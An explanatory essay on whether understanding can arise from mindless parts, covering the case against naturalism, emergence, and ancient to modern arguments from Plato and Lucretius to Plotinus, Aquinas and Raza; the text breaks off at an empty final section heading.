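# Whether understanding can arise from parts that do not understand

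## The argument and its terms

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether a thing that understands can consist entirely of parts that understand nothing. A simple mathematical example shows the difficulty. Two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because each leaves one unit over when divided into pairs, and the two leftover units form another pair. A person who follows this understands why it must be true of all odd numbers. No cell in that person's brain understands this. A nerve cell receives and sends signals, while the molecules inside it do neither.

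Naturalism is the view that everything, including minds, belongs to nature and ultimately arises from things that have no mind. In *The Material Mind* (2025), Max Kistler gives a version in which people consist of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms, with no further ingredient. Alvin Plantinga, in *Against Materialism* (2006), defends the contrary view that human persons are not material objects, which he traces back at least to Plato.

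"Understanding" in this dispute means grasping what something means, why it is so or what follows from it. Merely producing the right response does not count. A child can learn to answer "even" whenever a teacher names two odd numbers without ever seeing why their sum is even. The child lacks insight, which is the act of seeing that something is so or why it is so.

### Four steps

The argument against naturalism has had many authors and many forms. Most of them fit this pattern:

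1. A whole has only those properties that follow from its parts and their arrangement.
2. Understanding does not follow from any arrangement of parts that lack it.
3. We understand, and we know at first hand that we do.
4. So what understands in us is not a whole of such parts.

The argument is valid, so a naturalist must reject one of its premises. Many reject step 2 and hold that the right arrangement of parts does yield understanding. Others reject step 1 and hold that a complex whole can have properties that its parts and their arrangement do not account for. Eliminativists, as Kistler describes them, reject step 3. They hold that no real property corresponds to our psychological words, and that when someone reports a memory, the only real causes are events in neurons.

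Step 4 does not settle what kind of thing understands. Plantinga thinks it is immaterial. Thomas Nagel, in *Panpsychism* (1979), starts from nearly the same premises but reaches a different conclusion. His "nonemergence" corresponds to step 1 and his "nonreductionism" to step 2, but he adds that there is no soul and that living bodies are made of ordinary matter. Matter once in the sun could become part of grass, then of a cow's milk, and then of the brain of a child whose mother drank the milk. Nagel reasons that if any matter can come to compose a thinking creature, then all matter must have some non-physical properties from which mind follows when the matter is combined in the right way. This is panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of nature already have some form of mind or experience. Nagel found each premise more plausible than its denial, but he was less sure that any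 of them was more plausible than the denial of panpsychism.

Step 1 is too strong, because some properties of a thing depend on what lies outside it. A woman becomes a widow when her spouse dies, even if nothing in her body changes. Nagel therefore exempts relations between a system and something else, and understanding may be partly such a relation. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a 1995 survey of the computer model of the mind, Ned Block imagines particles in a swamp coming together by chance into an exact duplicate of your brain. Connected to suitable inputs and outputs, it could do arithmetic. But no information about Bernini or the Pantheon has ever reached it, so Block denies that it could think that Bernini vandalized the Pantheon, even while it goes through the same process that constitutes that thought in you. The swamp brain lacks intentionality, the feature of thoughts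 and words by which they are about something. If Block is right, "arrangement" in step 1 has to include a brain's surroundings and its past. This is consistent with naturalism, which gives the same account of the surroundings. But someone who looks for understanding by examining the parts of a single brain may be leaving out some of what it depends on.

### The fallacy of composition

It is a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole has or lacks a property only because each part has or lacks it. A shorter argument commits this fallacy by concluding that the brain does not understand because no part of it does. The logic site Fallacy Files gives a similar counterexample, in which the human body is visible even though it consists of cells too small to see.

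Some inferences from parts to wholes are good. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst argue in *The fallacies of composition and division* that a property passes safely from parts to whole only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard for its kind. "Cheap" is not absolute, and a designer chair made of cheap materials can be expensive. Second, the property must be independent of structure. "Triangular" is not, because four triangles can make a larger triangle or a rectangle, depending on their arrangement. "Poisonous" is not either, since sodium and chlorine are both deadly but together make table salt.

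Weight is different from all of these, because a machine's weight in kilograms is the sum of the weights of its parts. A machine built of light parts still need not count as light, since the standard for machines differs from the standard for parts. Philosophers call a property like weight in kilograms resultant, meaning that it follows from properties of the same kind in the parts.

So if understanding depends on structure, we can conclude nothing about the brain from the mindlessness of each cell. But the two sides dispute whether it does depend on structure, and the charge of fallacy cannot settle that. The charge defeats one argument without giving anyone a reason to believe that cells in combination do understand. With the triangles, we can see how the arrangement produces the new shape, and with salt, a chemist can explain why the compound is harmless. Step 2 is the critic of naturalism's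 claim that no comparable explanation of understanding is possible, whatever the arrangement.

Careful versions of the argument include the claim that parts without understanding cannot produce it by interacting. *Plantinga on Materialism and Intentionality*, by Amir Horowitz, reconstructs Plantinga's case in two parts. The first is that, for a materialist, intentionality is not a basic property of the brain or of anything in it. The second is that interactions among physical items cannot bring it about either. Most materialists could readily accept the first part. Horowitz is right to target the second, arguing that there is no reason to think interactions cannot determine what a thought is about. Citing the fallacy of composition does not answer Plantinga, because he does not infer that the whole lacks intentionality merely from the fact that its parts lack it.

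### Two gates that cannot add

A half-adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits. In binary, "10" stands for two, so the circuit has to produce "10" when both inputs are 1. It contains two gates, each of which takes both inputs and gives one output. The AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. The exclusive-or (XOR) gate gives 1 if the inputs differ, and otherwise 0. The AND gate's output is the left-hand digit of the answer (the carry), and the XOR gate's output is the right-hand digit.

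| Inputs | AND gate (carry) | XOR gate (digit) | Answer in binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | zero |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 | one |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 | one |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | two |

Neither gate can add on its own. The AND gate gives 0 for 0 and 1, when the sum is 1. The XOR gate gets three of the four sums right, but gives 0 for 1 and 1. The way a gate works doesn't involve arithmetic either. One AND gate that Block describes has two switches in a circuit with an electromagnet, which pulls a third switch shut only when both are closed. In another, a cat on a leash strains hard enough to let a mouse in to its cheese only when two other mice are in view. The two devices are equivalent for the purposes of the circuit.

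The naturalist concludes that the circuit adds although no part of it does, and that anyone with the table and the wiring diagram can work out why. Nothing about the adding remains to be explained, and nothing has to be added to the two gates. Block goes further and explains how gates that can be described using only numerals, the marks "0" and "1", form a circuit whose work can only be described by mentioning numbers. The marks "1" and "1" lead to the mark "10", just as the numbers one and one have the sum two. Because this match holds in every case, a device that only shuffles marks can add. Block thinks the brain may work in the same way. On this account, its simplest processors are "meaning-blind", but evolution and learning have matched the causal relations among its symbols to rational relations among the symbols' meanings.

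Critics of naturalism can accept every line of the table. They reply that the circuit produces the right response, and that nobody doubted mindless parts could combine to do that. In binary, an odd number ends in 1 and an even number in 0, so when the XOR gate gives 0 for 1 and 1, it gives the last digit of the sum of any two odd numbers. Its output always agrees with the theorem with which we began, but the gate has no insight into why the theorem holds. Joining it to an AND gate improves the answers without adding any insight.

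Block also points out that the numbers depend on how we label the voltages. The same physical gate can be an AND gate or an "either or both" gate, depending on which of two voltages we call 1. If we reverse the labels throughout the half-adder, the unchanged circuit gives one for 0 and 0, two for 0 and 1, and three for 1 and 1, so it now computes the sum plus one. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle made the more general claim that whether a thing computes at all depends on an observer.

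The half-adder completely refutes the short argument from parts to whole, but it is only an analogy against step 2, because step 2 concerns understanding and a half-adder doesn't understand anything. Block acknowledges this limit. He writes that the computer model naturally accounts for intelligence, which he takes to be a capacity to solve problems, decide and figure things out, but does not automatically account for intentionality.

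### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if the parts lack it but it follows from the parts and their arrangement. The half-adder's capacity to add is an example. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it does not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers (2002) draws the line at the same place, by asking whether someone could in principle deduce the facts about the whole from the facts about the parts. But he reserves the term "weak emergence" for unexpected results. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Patterns called gliders follow from the rules and the starting position, but hardly anyone reading the rules would foresee them. Properties that no part has are too common to interest him, since file cabinets and XOR gates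 have them too. Surprise depends on the observer, but step 2 is about what follows from what, so the wider definition is more useful for the argument about minds.

Strong emergence is lawful. The philosopher C. D. Broad, whose 1925 definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes, held that the same parts in the same arrangement always have the same emergent property. He denied that anyone could deduce the property from knowing how the parts behave alone or in other combinations. The link between the parts and the property is a law of nature in its own right. This makes strong emergence, unlike weak emergence, incompatible with physicalism, which the encyclopedia defines as the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and completely determine everything in nature. Naturalism is broader, so a philosopher may reject step 1 and stay a naturalist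 by saying that minds arise from mindless things by a special law, but must then accept a law that applies only when matter reaches a certain organisation. Robert Koons, in *Epistemological Objections*, counts such a position as a form of anti-materialism.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything is strongly emergent. Early in the twentieth century, many thought chemical properties were. A ruby is red, though the aluminium, oxygen and chromium in it are not, and nobody then could have predicted a crystal's colour from its atoms. Quantum physics later explained many such properties. Kistler concludes that emergence in this sense is provisional, since what looks underivable today will probably turn out to be derivable. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Nagel accepts no cases, arguing that when a property of a whole seems not to follow from its parts,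 we should conclude that we have not yet found something about the parts, or some further part.

Kistler's induction has force because the list of past successes is long. But those were successes in explaining how things behave and affect other things, and someone who accepts step 2 will deny that understanding belongs on the list.

### What the argument is about

"Mind" covers several things, including understanding, self-knowledge and felt experience, and the premises are not equally plausible for each. Self-knowledge is a thinker's knowledge of its own present thinking, including awareness of a thought while thinking it. Felt experience is what it is like to taste salt or to be in pain. We can at least imagine one of these without another. For example, Block supposes that the swamp brain's experience is just like yours, though it has no thought about Bernini.

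The best-known modern defences of step 2 concern felt experience. Nagel argues that a creature unlike us could learn everything about the physical events in a human brain, but only a being with a similar point of view could fully understand what our experiences are like. He concludes that nobody can derive facts about what experiences are like from physical facts. He grants that behaviour, and inner states defined by their causes and effects, might follow from the physics of particles. Chalmers concedes more: a sufficiently powerful intellect that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the rest. Whether these arguments support step 2 therefore depends on what understanding includes. If understanding the proof about odd numbers means being able to explain it, apply it and spot a faulty version, neither Nagel nor Chalmers has given us a reason to accept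 step 2. If it also includes a conscious experience of seeing that the sum must be even, their arguments apply to at least that part of understanding.

Self-knowledge is the evidence for step 3, and in some versions of the argument it is also what no whole made of parts could have. This evidence can be wrong in particular cases, as when people feel that they have seen why a theorem holds and then discover a gap in the proof. But step 3 requires only that we sometimes understand, so one mistaken feeling of insight does not undermine it.

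Whether mindless parts can give rise to understanding is also a different question from whether anyone can explain how. People knew that fire boils water long before they knew why. Nagel thinks it is obvious that brain processes cause mental states, just as it is obvious that touching a hot pan causes pain, but he cannot understand how the process makes the pain necessary. His conclusion about what matter must be like depends on the view that a true cause necessitates its effect. If so, something in the constituents of the brain must make the mental state inevitable, and he thinks physics will never find it. Someone who thinks causation is only regular succession can reject this argument. People also disagree about how much an explanation has to show, and someone satisfied with a reliable correlation between brain states and thoughts has no reason to ask Nagel's question.

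## Ancient disputes over mind from mindless elements

### The tuning of a lyre

Plato's *Phaedo*, from the fourth century BCE, contains an early version of the view that a mind is an arrangement of mindless things. On the day of his death, Socrates argues that his soul will outlive his body. His friend Simmias objects that the same reasoning would imply that a lyre's tuning survives when someone smashes the lyre, because the tuning is invisible, bodiless and beautiful, while the lyre is wood and string. Yet the tuning is lost. Harold Fowler's 1914 translation calls it "harmony", but Simmias means the state of a well-tuned instrument. He suggests that heat, cold, moisture and dryness hold the body together as tension holds the strings, and that the soul is the right mixture of these elements. On this view, when illness upsets the mixture, the soul perishes at once, though the corpse lasts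 much longer.

Simmias gives up this view almost immediately, for a reason that has little to do with composites. He already believes that learning is remembering what the soul knew before birth, and a tuning cannot exist before its lyre. Plato then has Socrates attack the view in a way that does not depend on a life before birth:

1. A composite cannot be in any state other than that of its elements, or do or undergo anything that they do not.
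2. So a tuning must follow the strings, and can never lead or oppose them.
3. The soul does lead and oppose the body, as when a thirsty man refuses to drink.
4. So the soul is not a tuning.

Simmias accepts the first premise too quickly. If it means that whatever is true of the whole is true of each element, the lyre is a counterexample, because being in tune is a relation among strings and no string is in tune by itself. On a weaker reading, the states of all the elements together fix the state of the whole, so nobody can change the tuning without changing some string. This weaker premise is true, but Simmias can accept it and keep his theory. It is close to step 1 of the general argument against naturalism, and Samuel Clarke relied on a related premise about composites in 1706.

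Socrates's remaining objection is that the soul can oppose the body, as when a thirsty man refuses to drink. But part of a system can oppose what the rest is doing. Many steam engines had a governor, a pair of weights that spun with the engine and swung outwards as it sped up, closing the steam valve. A defender of Simmias can say that, similarly, one part of the thirsty man's body retains the doctor's advice and restrains another. The lyre was a poor example for Simmias to choose, because it has no part that tightens a slack string. If the soul is an arrangement, it must be one that regulates itself.

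Plato also gives Socrates an argument from degrees. One lyre may be better tuned than another, but no soul is more of a soul than another. So if the soul is a tuning and virtue is being in tune, all souls must be equally good, which Simmias agrees is absurd. This argument seems weaker, because two lyres can be equally well tuned to different scales, and virtue could depend on the scale.

### Zeno's thinking world

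Zeno of Citium, who founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE, argued from the existence of minds to a mind in whatever produced them. Cicero reports the argument in *On the Nature of the Gods* (II.22), and David Hahm (1977), in *The Origins of Stoic Cosmology*, translates it along with its relatives. In outline:

1. Nothing that lacks soul and reason can generate a being that has them.
2. The world generates beings that have soul and reason.
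3. So the world has soul and reason.

Zeno also argued by analogy that if an olive tree bore flutes that played tunes, nobody would doubt that the tree had some knowledge of flute playing. *Zeno of Citium (334–262/1 BCE)* gives his biological version of the argument, that whatever emits the seed of something rational is itself rational.

The first premise is about producers, whereas Socrates' premise was about parts. Plotinus, in the third century CE, connected the two by denying that mindless bodies could combine to generate a mind. Zeno also reasoned about parts, but from part to whole. He argued that nothing without sensation can have sentient parts, and that the world has sentient parts, so the world has sensation. The first of these claims fails as a general rule, since a ship with a crew aboard feels nothing. Hahm points out that Zeno takes living things to be organic parts of the world,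 as a hand is part of a body. But someone who doubts that the world is an animal will also doubt that living things are its organic parts.

Zeno was a materialist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, his school held that only bodies exist, because only bodies can act or be acted upon, and that the soul and even wisdom are bodies. The Stoics thought that a fiery breath runs through everything. It only holds a stone together, but in a plant it also accounts for growth, and in an animal it is soul. So Zeno thought that the universe as a whole has a mind and that our minds come from it, but not that every pebble has one. This view differs from both naturalism and the panpsychism that Nagel considered.

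Ricardo Salles (2018), in *Why is the Cosmos Intelligent? (1)*, separates two claims in these Stoic proofs, that the world is the ultimate cause of our intelligence and that the world must therefore be intelligent itself. A naturalist can grant the first claim. The second assumes that causes resemble their effects, at least where minds are concerned, and the example of flutes growing on an olive tree does not establish this. The flutes astonish us because we know how trees and flutes normally come about, but we have no such experience of worlds.

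Zeno's opponents answered him with parodies. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote around 200 CE, preserved two of them in *Against the Physicists*, but neither replies to the syllogism about generation. The more famous one is by Alexinus of Elis, whom *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* describes as Zeno's professed antagonist. It answers Zeno's argument that the world has reason because what has reason is better than what lacks it, and nothing is better than the world. Alexinus replied that what is poetic is also better than what is not, and what is grammatical is better than what is not, so the world must be a poet and a grammarian. The Stoics answered that reason is better without qualification and poetry isn't, since Archilochus was a poet and Socrates was not, but that did not make Archilochus the better man. This exchange is about what is best and does not address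 the question of origins.

The other parody in Sextus is of an older argument that inspired Zeno's. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates says that the earth and water in our bodies are small portions of what is in the world, and asks whether we suppose that mind alone came to us from nowhere. Critics replied that we also contain bile, phlegm and blood, so there must be a great stock of those in the world as well. Xenophon's defenders objected that earth and water are simple, while bile and blood are compounds that form from simple things. This distinction blocks the parody, but it requires the defenders to concede that a compound can have a nature that none of its elements has. A naturalist will say that a mind is like bile in this respect, so the defenders need some reason for counting mind among the simple things.

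In the third book of Cicero's dialogue (III.23), the sceptic Cotta parodies the syllogism about generation. He remarks that the world also produces musicians, and asks whether he must therefore admit that the world plays the lyre. A Stoic could reply that lyre playing is just one use of reason, so a source with reason has all it needs to produce musicians. That reply is fair, but it gives up the strict rule, because it allows a cause to produce an ability it lacks as long as it has enough to account for that ability. The remaining dispute is whether mindless matter has enough to account for reason, and the syllogism assumes that it does not.

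### Lucretius and the laughing atoms

Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BCE, set out the physics of the Greek philosopher Epicurus in Latin verse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lucretius* judges him a faithful reporter of the doctrine. In the second book of *De Rerum Natura* (*On the Nature of Things*, cited here in William Leonard's 1916 translation), he denies that atoms have colour, heat, sound, taste or smell. He compares nature, which builds from such atoms, to a perfumer who starts with a scentless oil so as not to spoil the myrrh and marjoram. At line 865 he begins to argue that atoms have no sensation either.

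He begins with transformations that anyone can observe. Rivers, leaves and pastures turn into cattle, cattle into human bodies, and human bodies into the strength of wild beasts and birds. Nature turns food into living flesh and its senses, much as it draws fire out of dry logs. Eggs become chicks, and worms crawl out of dung when rain has soaked the ground.

An obvious objection is that someone can mix water, earth and wood all day without producing anything that feels. Lucretius replies that he never said everything produces sensation under all conditions. In his view, sensation depends on how small the atoms are, their shapes, and how they move and are arranged. Logs and clods of earth lack the right arrangement until rain and rot rearrange their atoms.

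Lucretius next asks what would follow if atoms did feel. Each might have the kind of sensation that belongs to a part of an animal, but a part feels only in connection with the whole, and a severed hand feels nothing. Or each might feel as a whole animal does. The atoms would then be little animals, and since animals die, they could hardly be the everlasting basis of things. Even if they could, combining them would produce only a crowd of living things, as when people, cattle or wild beasts gather without fusing into a new creature. And if atoms give up their own sensation on entering a body and take on another, there was no point in giving them any.

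This is the strongest part of the passage, and the rest of Lucretius's case needs it. Nagel used the same kind of observation to argue that all matter has hidden properties from which mind follows, and the change of food into flesh is compatible with either conclusion. Lucretius's argument about a crowd of minds gives a reason to prefer his own, since little minds in the atoms would not explain the one mind in the animal. The argument is weaker against Nagel, because his hidden properties need not be little minds, but it shows that adding sensation to the parts still leaves the mind of the whole unexplained.

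Lucretius then says that a heavy blow breaks up the arrangement of the atoms, blocks the motions that sustain life and drives the soul out through the pores. After a lighter blow, the surviving motions may prevail, return each part to its course and restore the senses. He holds that we feel pain when something shakes the particles in our flesh out of place, and pleasure when they settle back. An atom has no smaller particles inside it that could be displaced or settle back, so it can feel neither.

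Someone knocked unconscious does recover with the same atoms, or nearly the same, so sensation must depend on more than which atoms are present. But this does not show that their arrangement is enough. Damage to a lyre can stop the music and repairs can bring it back, but the lyre still needs a player. Lucretius himself says in his third book that the soul contains breath, heat and air, but that these cannot produce the motions of sensation, so there must be a fourth, nameless substance of very small and mobile atoms. He holds that these atoms also feel nothing, and he never explains why their motion should amount to feeling.

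Lucretius ends the passage with a joke about the view that animals need sentient atoms in order to feel. On that view, people would need special atoms that laugh, weep, discuss the composition of the world and wonder what atoms they themselves are made of. Those atoms would need laughing and thinking atoms of their own, and so on without end. Lucretius calls this "raving nonsense". He argues that people can laugh without laughing atoms, and think and reason without wise and eloquent ones, so he sees no reason why things that feel can't also be made of atoms that don't.

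This refutes the view that every property of a whole must already be in its parts, since laughter alone is a counterexample. But when Lucretius turns to reasoning, he assumes what his opponent denies, that people think even though they consist of unthinking atoms. He then uses this premise to support a conclusion about sensation. Plato would have accepted that no atom is wise and concluded that what reasons in us does not consist of atoms.

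The evidence about worms was false. In 1668 Francesco Redi put meat in jars, covered some of them, and found maggots only on the meat that flies could reach, because maggots hatch from flies' eggs. Lucretius does not need this example for his claim about what living things consist of, since the example of food becoming flesh supports it equally well. But only the worms seemed to show feeling creatures arising without a feeling parent, which Zeno's first premise rules out. The other examples don't show this, because food becomes flesh only inside a living animal and a chick comes from a hen. To answer Zeno, a naturalist needs some other account of how the first living things arose.

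### The power to intoxicate

Indian materialists of the Lokāyata or Cārvāka school taught that earth, water, fire and air are the only elements, and that consciousness arises from them when they form a living body. They compared this to fermentation, which produces the power to intoxicate from ingredients that do not have it. Most of what we know of the school comes from opponents who stated its views to refute them.

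Modern chemistry supports the comparison. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide by rearranging the sugar's atoms. The drink has a power that the sugar lacked, and a chemist can explain how it arose, which makes it a case of weak emergence. But the power to intoxicate is partly a power to change how a drinker feels and thinks. The chemistry of fermentation does not explain why there is anyone to feel drunk, so on that point the comparison presupposes a mind.

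One Hindu reply denies that the power to intoxicate is new in the mixture. The *Sāṃkhya Sūtras*, a late compilation of Sāṃkhya doctrine, argue that consciousness cannot belong to the elements in combination because it is not found in them separately. They answer the example of drink by saying that each ingredient already has a slight power to intoxicate, which shows itself in the mixture. Sāṃkhya thinkers held as a general doctrine that an effect already exists in its cause. Chemistry contradicts this account of drink, since sugar contains no alcohol. If they mean only that sugar can become alcohol, the materialist will agree and say that the elements can become conscious in the same sense.

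The seventh-century philosopher Dharmakīrti rejected hidden powers of this kind. In his *Pramāṇavārttika* (*Commentary on Valid Cognition*), he compares believing in them to believing in a hundred unseen elephants on the tip of a blade of grass. As a Buddhist, he did not believe in a lasting soul either. He held that each moment of awareness arises chiefly from an earlier one, with the body only assisting. He argued that if minds could come from the elements without any earlier awareness, all matter ought to come alive, because creatures are born from moisture in every patch of earth.

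Dharmakīrti relied on the same false biology as Lucretius but drew the opposite conclusion. If no creatures are born from moisture, he has less reason to say that one portion of earth is as fit for life as another. Even if some are, a materialist could answer, as Lucretius did, that everything depends on the arrangement of the elements. Dharmakīrti's remaining support is the principle that only awareness can be the main cause of awareness. This is close to Zeno's first premise, applied to successive moments of a mind instead of to a world and its offspring. Dharmakīrti follows the principle consistently, concluding that a newborn's first awareness must come from an earlier life and that the series has no beginning. This gives every mental event a mental cause but does not explain why there is awareness at all.

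Śaṅkara, a Hindu philosopher of the Advaita Vedānta school who probably lived in the eighth century, discusses the example of drink in his commentary on the *Brahma Sūtras* (III.3.53–54). The materialists' main evidence, as he presents it, is that we find consciousness only where there is a living body. He first replies that consciousness cannot belong to the body in the way that shape does, because a corpse keeps its shape and colour for a time but not its memory or movement. A materialist can accept this. Wine that turns to vinegar may keep its colour but lose its power to intoxicate, because of a change the eye does not see.

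Śaṅkara's example of a lamp is harder to answer. In a dark room we can see only while a lamp is lit, yet seeing is not a property of the lamp. In the same way, consciousness might need a body without being a property of one. This also applies to Lucretius's case of the blow. The materialist's best response is that we can study people who see without lamps, in daylight, but nobody has studied a mind without a body. Śaṅkara replies that we cannot rule out that a mind passes from a dead body into another one. That leaves his view possible but does not show that the materialist is wrong.

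Śaṅkara also argues that consciousness cannot be a property of the elements, because we are conscious of the elements and everything they form. If consciousness were one of their properties, it would have to take itself as its object, and Śaṅkara thinks that nothing can act on itself. Fire does not burn itself, and even a trained acrobat cannot climb onto his own shoulders. A materialist can reply that acrobats do climb onto one another's shoulders, and that one process in a body may likewise have another as its object.

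## Self-knowledge as evidence that the mind has no parts

### Sextus's dilemma

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that a mind cannot know itself, much as Śaṅkara's acrobat cannot climb onto his own shoulders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that sceptics of his school looked for an equal and opposing argument to every argument, and that this led them to suspend judgement. He was therefore not trying to replace one theory of the mind with another.

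Galluzzo sets out the reasoning in *Plotinus and the Identity Theory of Truth*. If a mind knows itself, either the whole mind does the knowing or only a part does. If the whole mind does, nothing is left for it to know. If only a part does, we have to ask how that part knows itself, and the same choice comes back. A company has the same problem if one office audits all the others, because that office also needs an auditor, and a second auditing office would need a third.

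Sextus's case against the whole knowing the whole is the weaker half of his argument. It assumes that a knower cannot also be the thing it knows. But a candidate who votes for herself is both voter and candidate without being divided into parts. Sextus would need to explain why knowing is different.

In *Enneads* V.3.1, Plotinus argues that a compound in which one element perceives the rest is "merely something that knows something else". We can look at our own hands and feet, for example, but the sight that sees them does not see itself. He says we must therefore either show how a thing without parts can know itself or stop believing that anything truly does. He thinks the second option is absurd, so he concludes that the mind has no parts. Sextus agrees that a mind divided into knower and known has no true self-knowledge, but he gives up self-knowledge instead.

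In V.3.5 Plotinus adds that nothing in a divided mind settles which part should be the knower, and that whichever part does the knowing will see the other but not itself. He concludes that knower and known must be one thing before any division. Sextus thought an undivided knower would have nothing to know. Plotinus answers by pointing to Intellect, the divine mind that he thinks human minds share in. As Galluzzo explains, Intellect is identical with the Forms it thinks about, so in thinking of them it thinks of itself.

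This works only for a mind that is its own subject matter, and people think about rooms and numbers, which are not identical with anyone's mind. Raza, in *Plotinus' Self-Reflexivity Argument Against Materialism*, therefore starts from the ordinary awareness people have of their own thinking. Someone who thinks that the room is warm can be aware of thinking it at that moment, without turning her attention from the room to her own mind, and someone following the proof about odd numbers can be aware of following it. Raza distinguishes this awareness from introspection, a further thought about one's thinking that he admits is often mistaken. He holds that the awareness and the thought have the same content and form a genuine unity.

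### Plotinus against material souls

Why couldn't a body have this unity? Plotinus's answer, as Raza reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

1. A body has parts outside parts, and whatever it does consists of what its separate parts do.
2. So if a body thinks and is aware of thinking, one part does the thinking and another has the awareness.
3. But when we are aware of a thought as we think it, the thing that thinks is also the thing that is aware.
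4. So what thinks in us is not a body.

Plotinus supports the first premise by saying that a coloured body has its colour separately in each part, and that a thing can heat and chill at once only if it heats with one part and chills with another. The second example gives the premise too little support, because heat and cold exclude each other but thinking and awareness of thinking do not. Every part of a stone can be both warm and heavy. The Stoics, his main opponents here, would have rejected the premise for another reason. They believed that bodies can blend completely, as a little wine spreads through the sea, so a soul of fiery breath could be present throughout the body. Plotinus had to argue separately that such blending is impossible.

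Plotinus supports his conclusion with examples from perception. In IV.7.6 he argues that we can perceive an object as a whole only if a single perceiver grasps all of it. If one part of the soul received a face's eyes and another part its mouth, it would be as if I saw the eyes and you saw the mouth. (Kant examined a similar argument about the unity of thought in 1781.) In the next chapter he says that when a finger hurts, the damage is in the finger but the feeling is at the centre of consciousness. If the body passed the pain along from part to part, every part on the way would have its own pain, and the centre would feel only the pain of the part next to it. The *First Tractate* of the fourth *Ennead* describes the result as a crowd of isolated members, including a separate soul for the finger.

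Physiology has explained the example of the finger. People feel no pain along the nerves that carry the signals, and many amputees feel pain in a finger they no longer have. A pain can therefore seem to be in the finger when everything that produces it is elsewhere. The example of the face is harder to explain, because it concerns how separate pieces of information come to belong to one perceiver.

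Plotinus argues in IV.7.3 against the view that souls are made of atoms. He says that bodily materials resist both unity and sensation, and so could never produce something aware of itself. This asserts step 2 of the general argument without defending it. He also considers the view that a soul is a condition or modification of matter, which is close to what a modern naturalist means by organisation. He objects that this leaves the modification's origin unexplained, since matter does not "mould itself to pattern". But salt forms cubes as seawater dries, without anyone shaping them. And even if matter could not arrange itself, that would not show that it cannot think once it is arranged.

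Plotinus also argues that a soul made of constantly changing particles could have no memory or self-consciousness, because it would not stay the same. A naturalist can reply that a memory could survive the replacement of its particles if their arrangement lasts, just as a poem survives being copied onto new parchment.

This mattered to Plotinus because the treatise is about immortality. He reasons that anything put together from parts can be separated into them again, but that the soul is simple and so cannot perish in that way.

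### Proclus and Aquinas

Proclus, who led the Platonic school at Athens in the fifth century CE, generalized Plotinus's thought. In Proposition 15 of his *Elements of Theology*, he argues that everything capable of turning back on itself is incorporeal. He takes turning back on something to mean being joined to it. A body could turn back on itself as a whole only if each of its parts were joined to all the others, but the parts of a body lie in different places. Similarly, a sheet of paper can be folded so that one half covers the other, but not so that the whole sheet covers itself.

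The proof depends on treating knowledge as a kind of joining. A map on the wall of a town hall can show the whole town, including the town hall, while touching almost none of it. If knowing a thing is more like mapping it than being joined to it, the distance between parts of a brain does not prevent the brain from knowing itself.

Thomas Aquinas took up the idea in the thirteenth century, partly through the *Book of Causes*, an Arabic adaptation of Proclus that scholars read in Latin. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* (II.49), he argues that a body can act on itself only by having one part act on another. But the intellect, he says, understands the whole of itself, so it is not a body.

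Elsewhere, Aquinas describes self-knowledge in a way that makes this argument harder to defend. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I.87.3), he writes that understanding a stone is one act and understanding that one understands a stone is another. This is easier to believe than Plotinus's view that they are a single act, since we often think of something and then think about that thought. But if the acts are separate, nothing has to act on itself. A brain could be in one state and, a moment later, in another state that is about the first. Aquinas would insist that both acts belong to one intellect, but they could equally belong to one animal.

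### Raza's revision

Raza defends Plotinus's conclusion but thinks his premise about bodies is false, and offers three counterexamples. An electron has no parts, as far as physicists know, yet it takes part in gravitational, electromagnetic and weak interactions at the same time. A heart pumps blood and thumps. These are different activities, because we can imagine either without the other, and natural selection favoured hearts for the pumping, not the noise. A whole desk can hold up a laptop and warm in the sun at the same time.

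The electron is the best of these counterexamples, since it has no parts among which its activities could be divided. The heart is a doubtful one, because its sounds come mainly from the valves closing while the muscle does the pumping, so Plotinus could assign the two activities to different parts. But one good counterexample is enough, so Raza needs a principled difference between the electron's several activities and a thought that is aware of itself.

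He finds it in what he calls the Causal Condition, which is that everything a body does is due to efficient-causal relations with other bodies, in which one thing acts on another. The electron satisfies this condition because other things account for each of its interactions. Awareness of a thought does not seem to satisfy it, since on Raza's account the awareness arises within the thought, with no causal step in between. Further causes acting on a brain state might explain why it is about the room rather than lunch, but they would not explain why it is aware of itself. More complicated wiring would only add more external relations of the same kind.

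Raza argues that a thermostat is not a counterexample, although it seems to regulate itself, because each component acts on a different one and none acts on itself. The thermometer responds to the air, the controller to the thermometer, and the heater to the controller.

A materialist might say instead that self-awareness is strongly emergent and appears once a brain is complex enough. Raza replies that this concedes his point, because it amounts to saying that self-awareness has no explanation. He concludes that materialism is either false or leaves something real unexplained, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

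He thinks no materialist should question the Causal Condition, but the muon is a problem case close to his own example. It is a heavier relative of the electron and, like the electron, has no known parts. It decays after about two millionths of a second on average, and no other body has to set off the decay. This shows that a materialist can accept activity without an outside trigger, though it doesn't explain awareness.

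A more serious difficulty is that materialists recognise many non-causal relations. A loop, for example, is part of a knot without acting on it. If the brain state that is my awareness of a thought contains the thought as a part, the relation between them is as internal and immediate as Raza requires, and everything involved is physical. This does not explain why containing a thought in this way should amount to awareness of it, but that is the general difficulty with step 2, and the ban on internal relations does not make it worse.

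### One brain process scanning another

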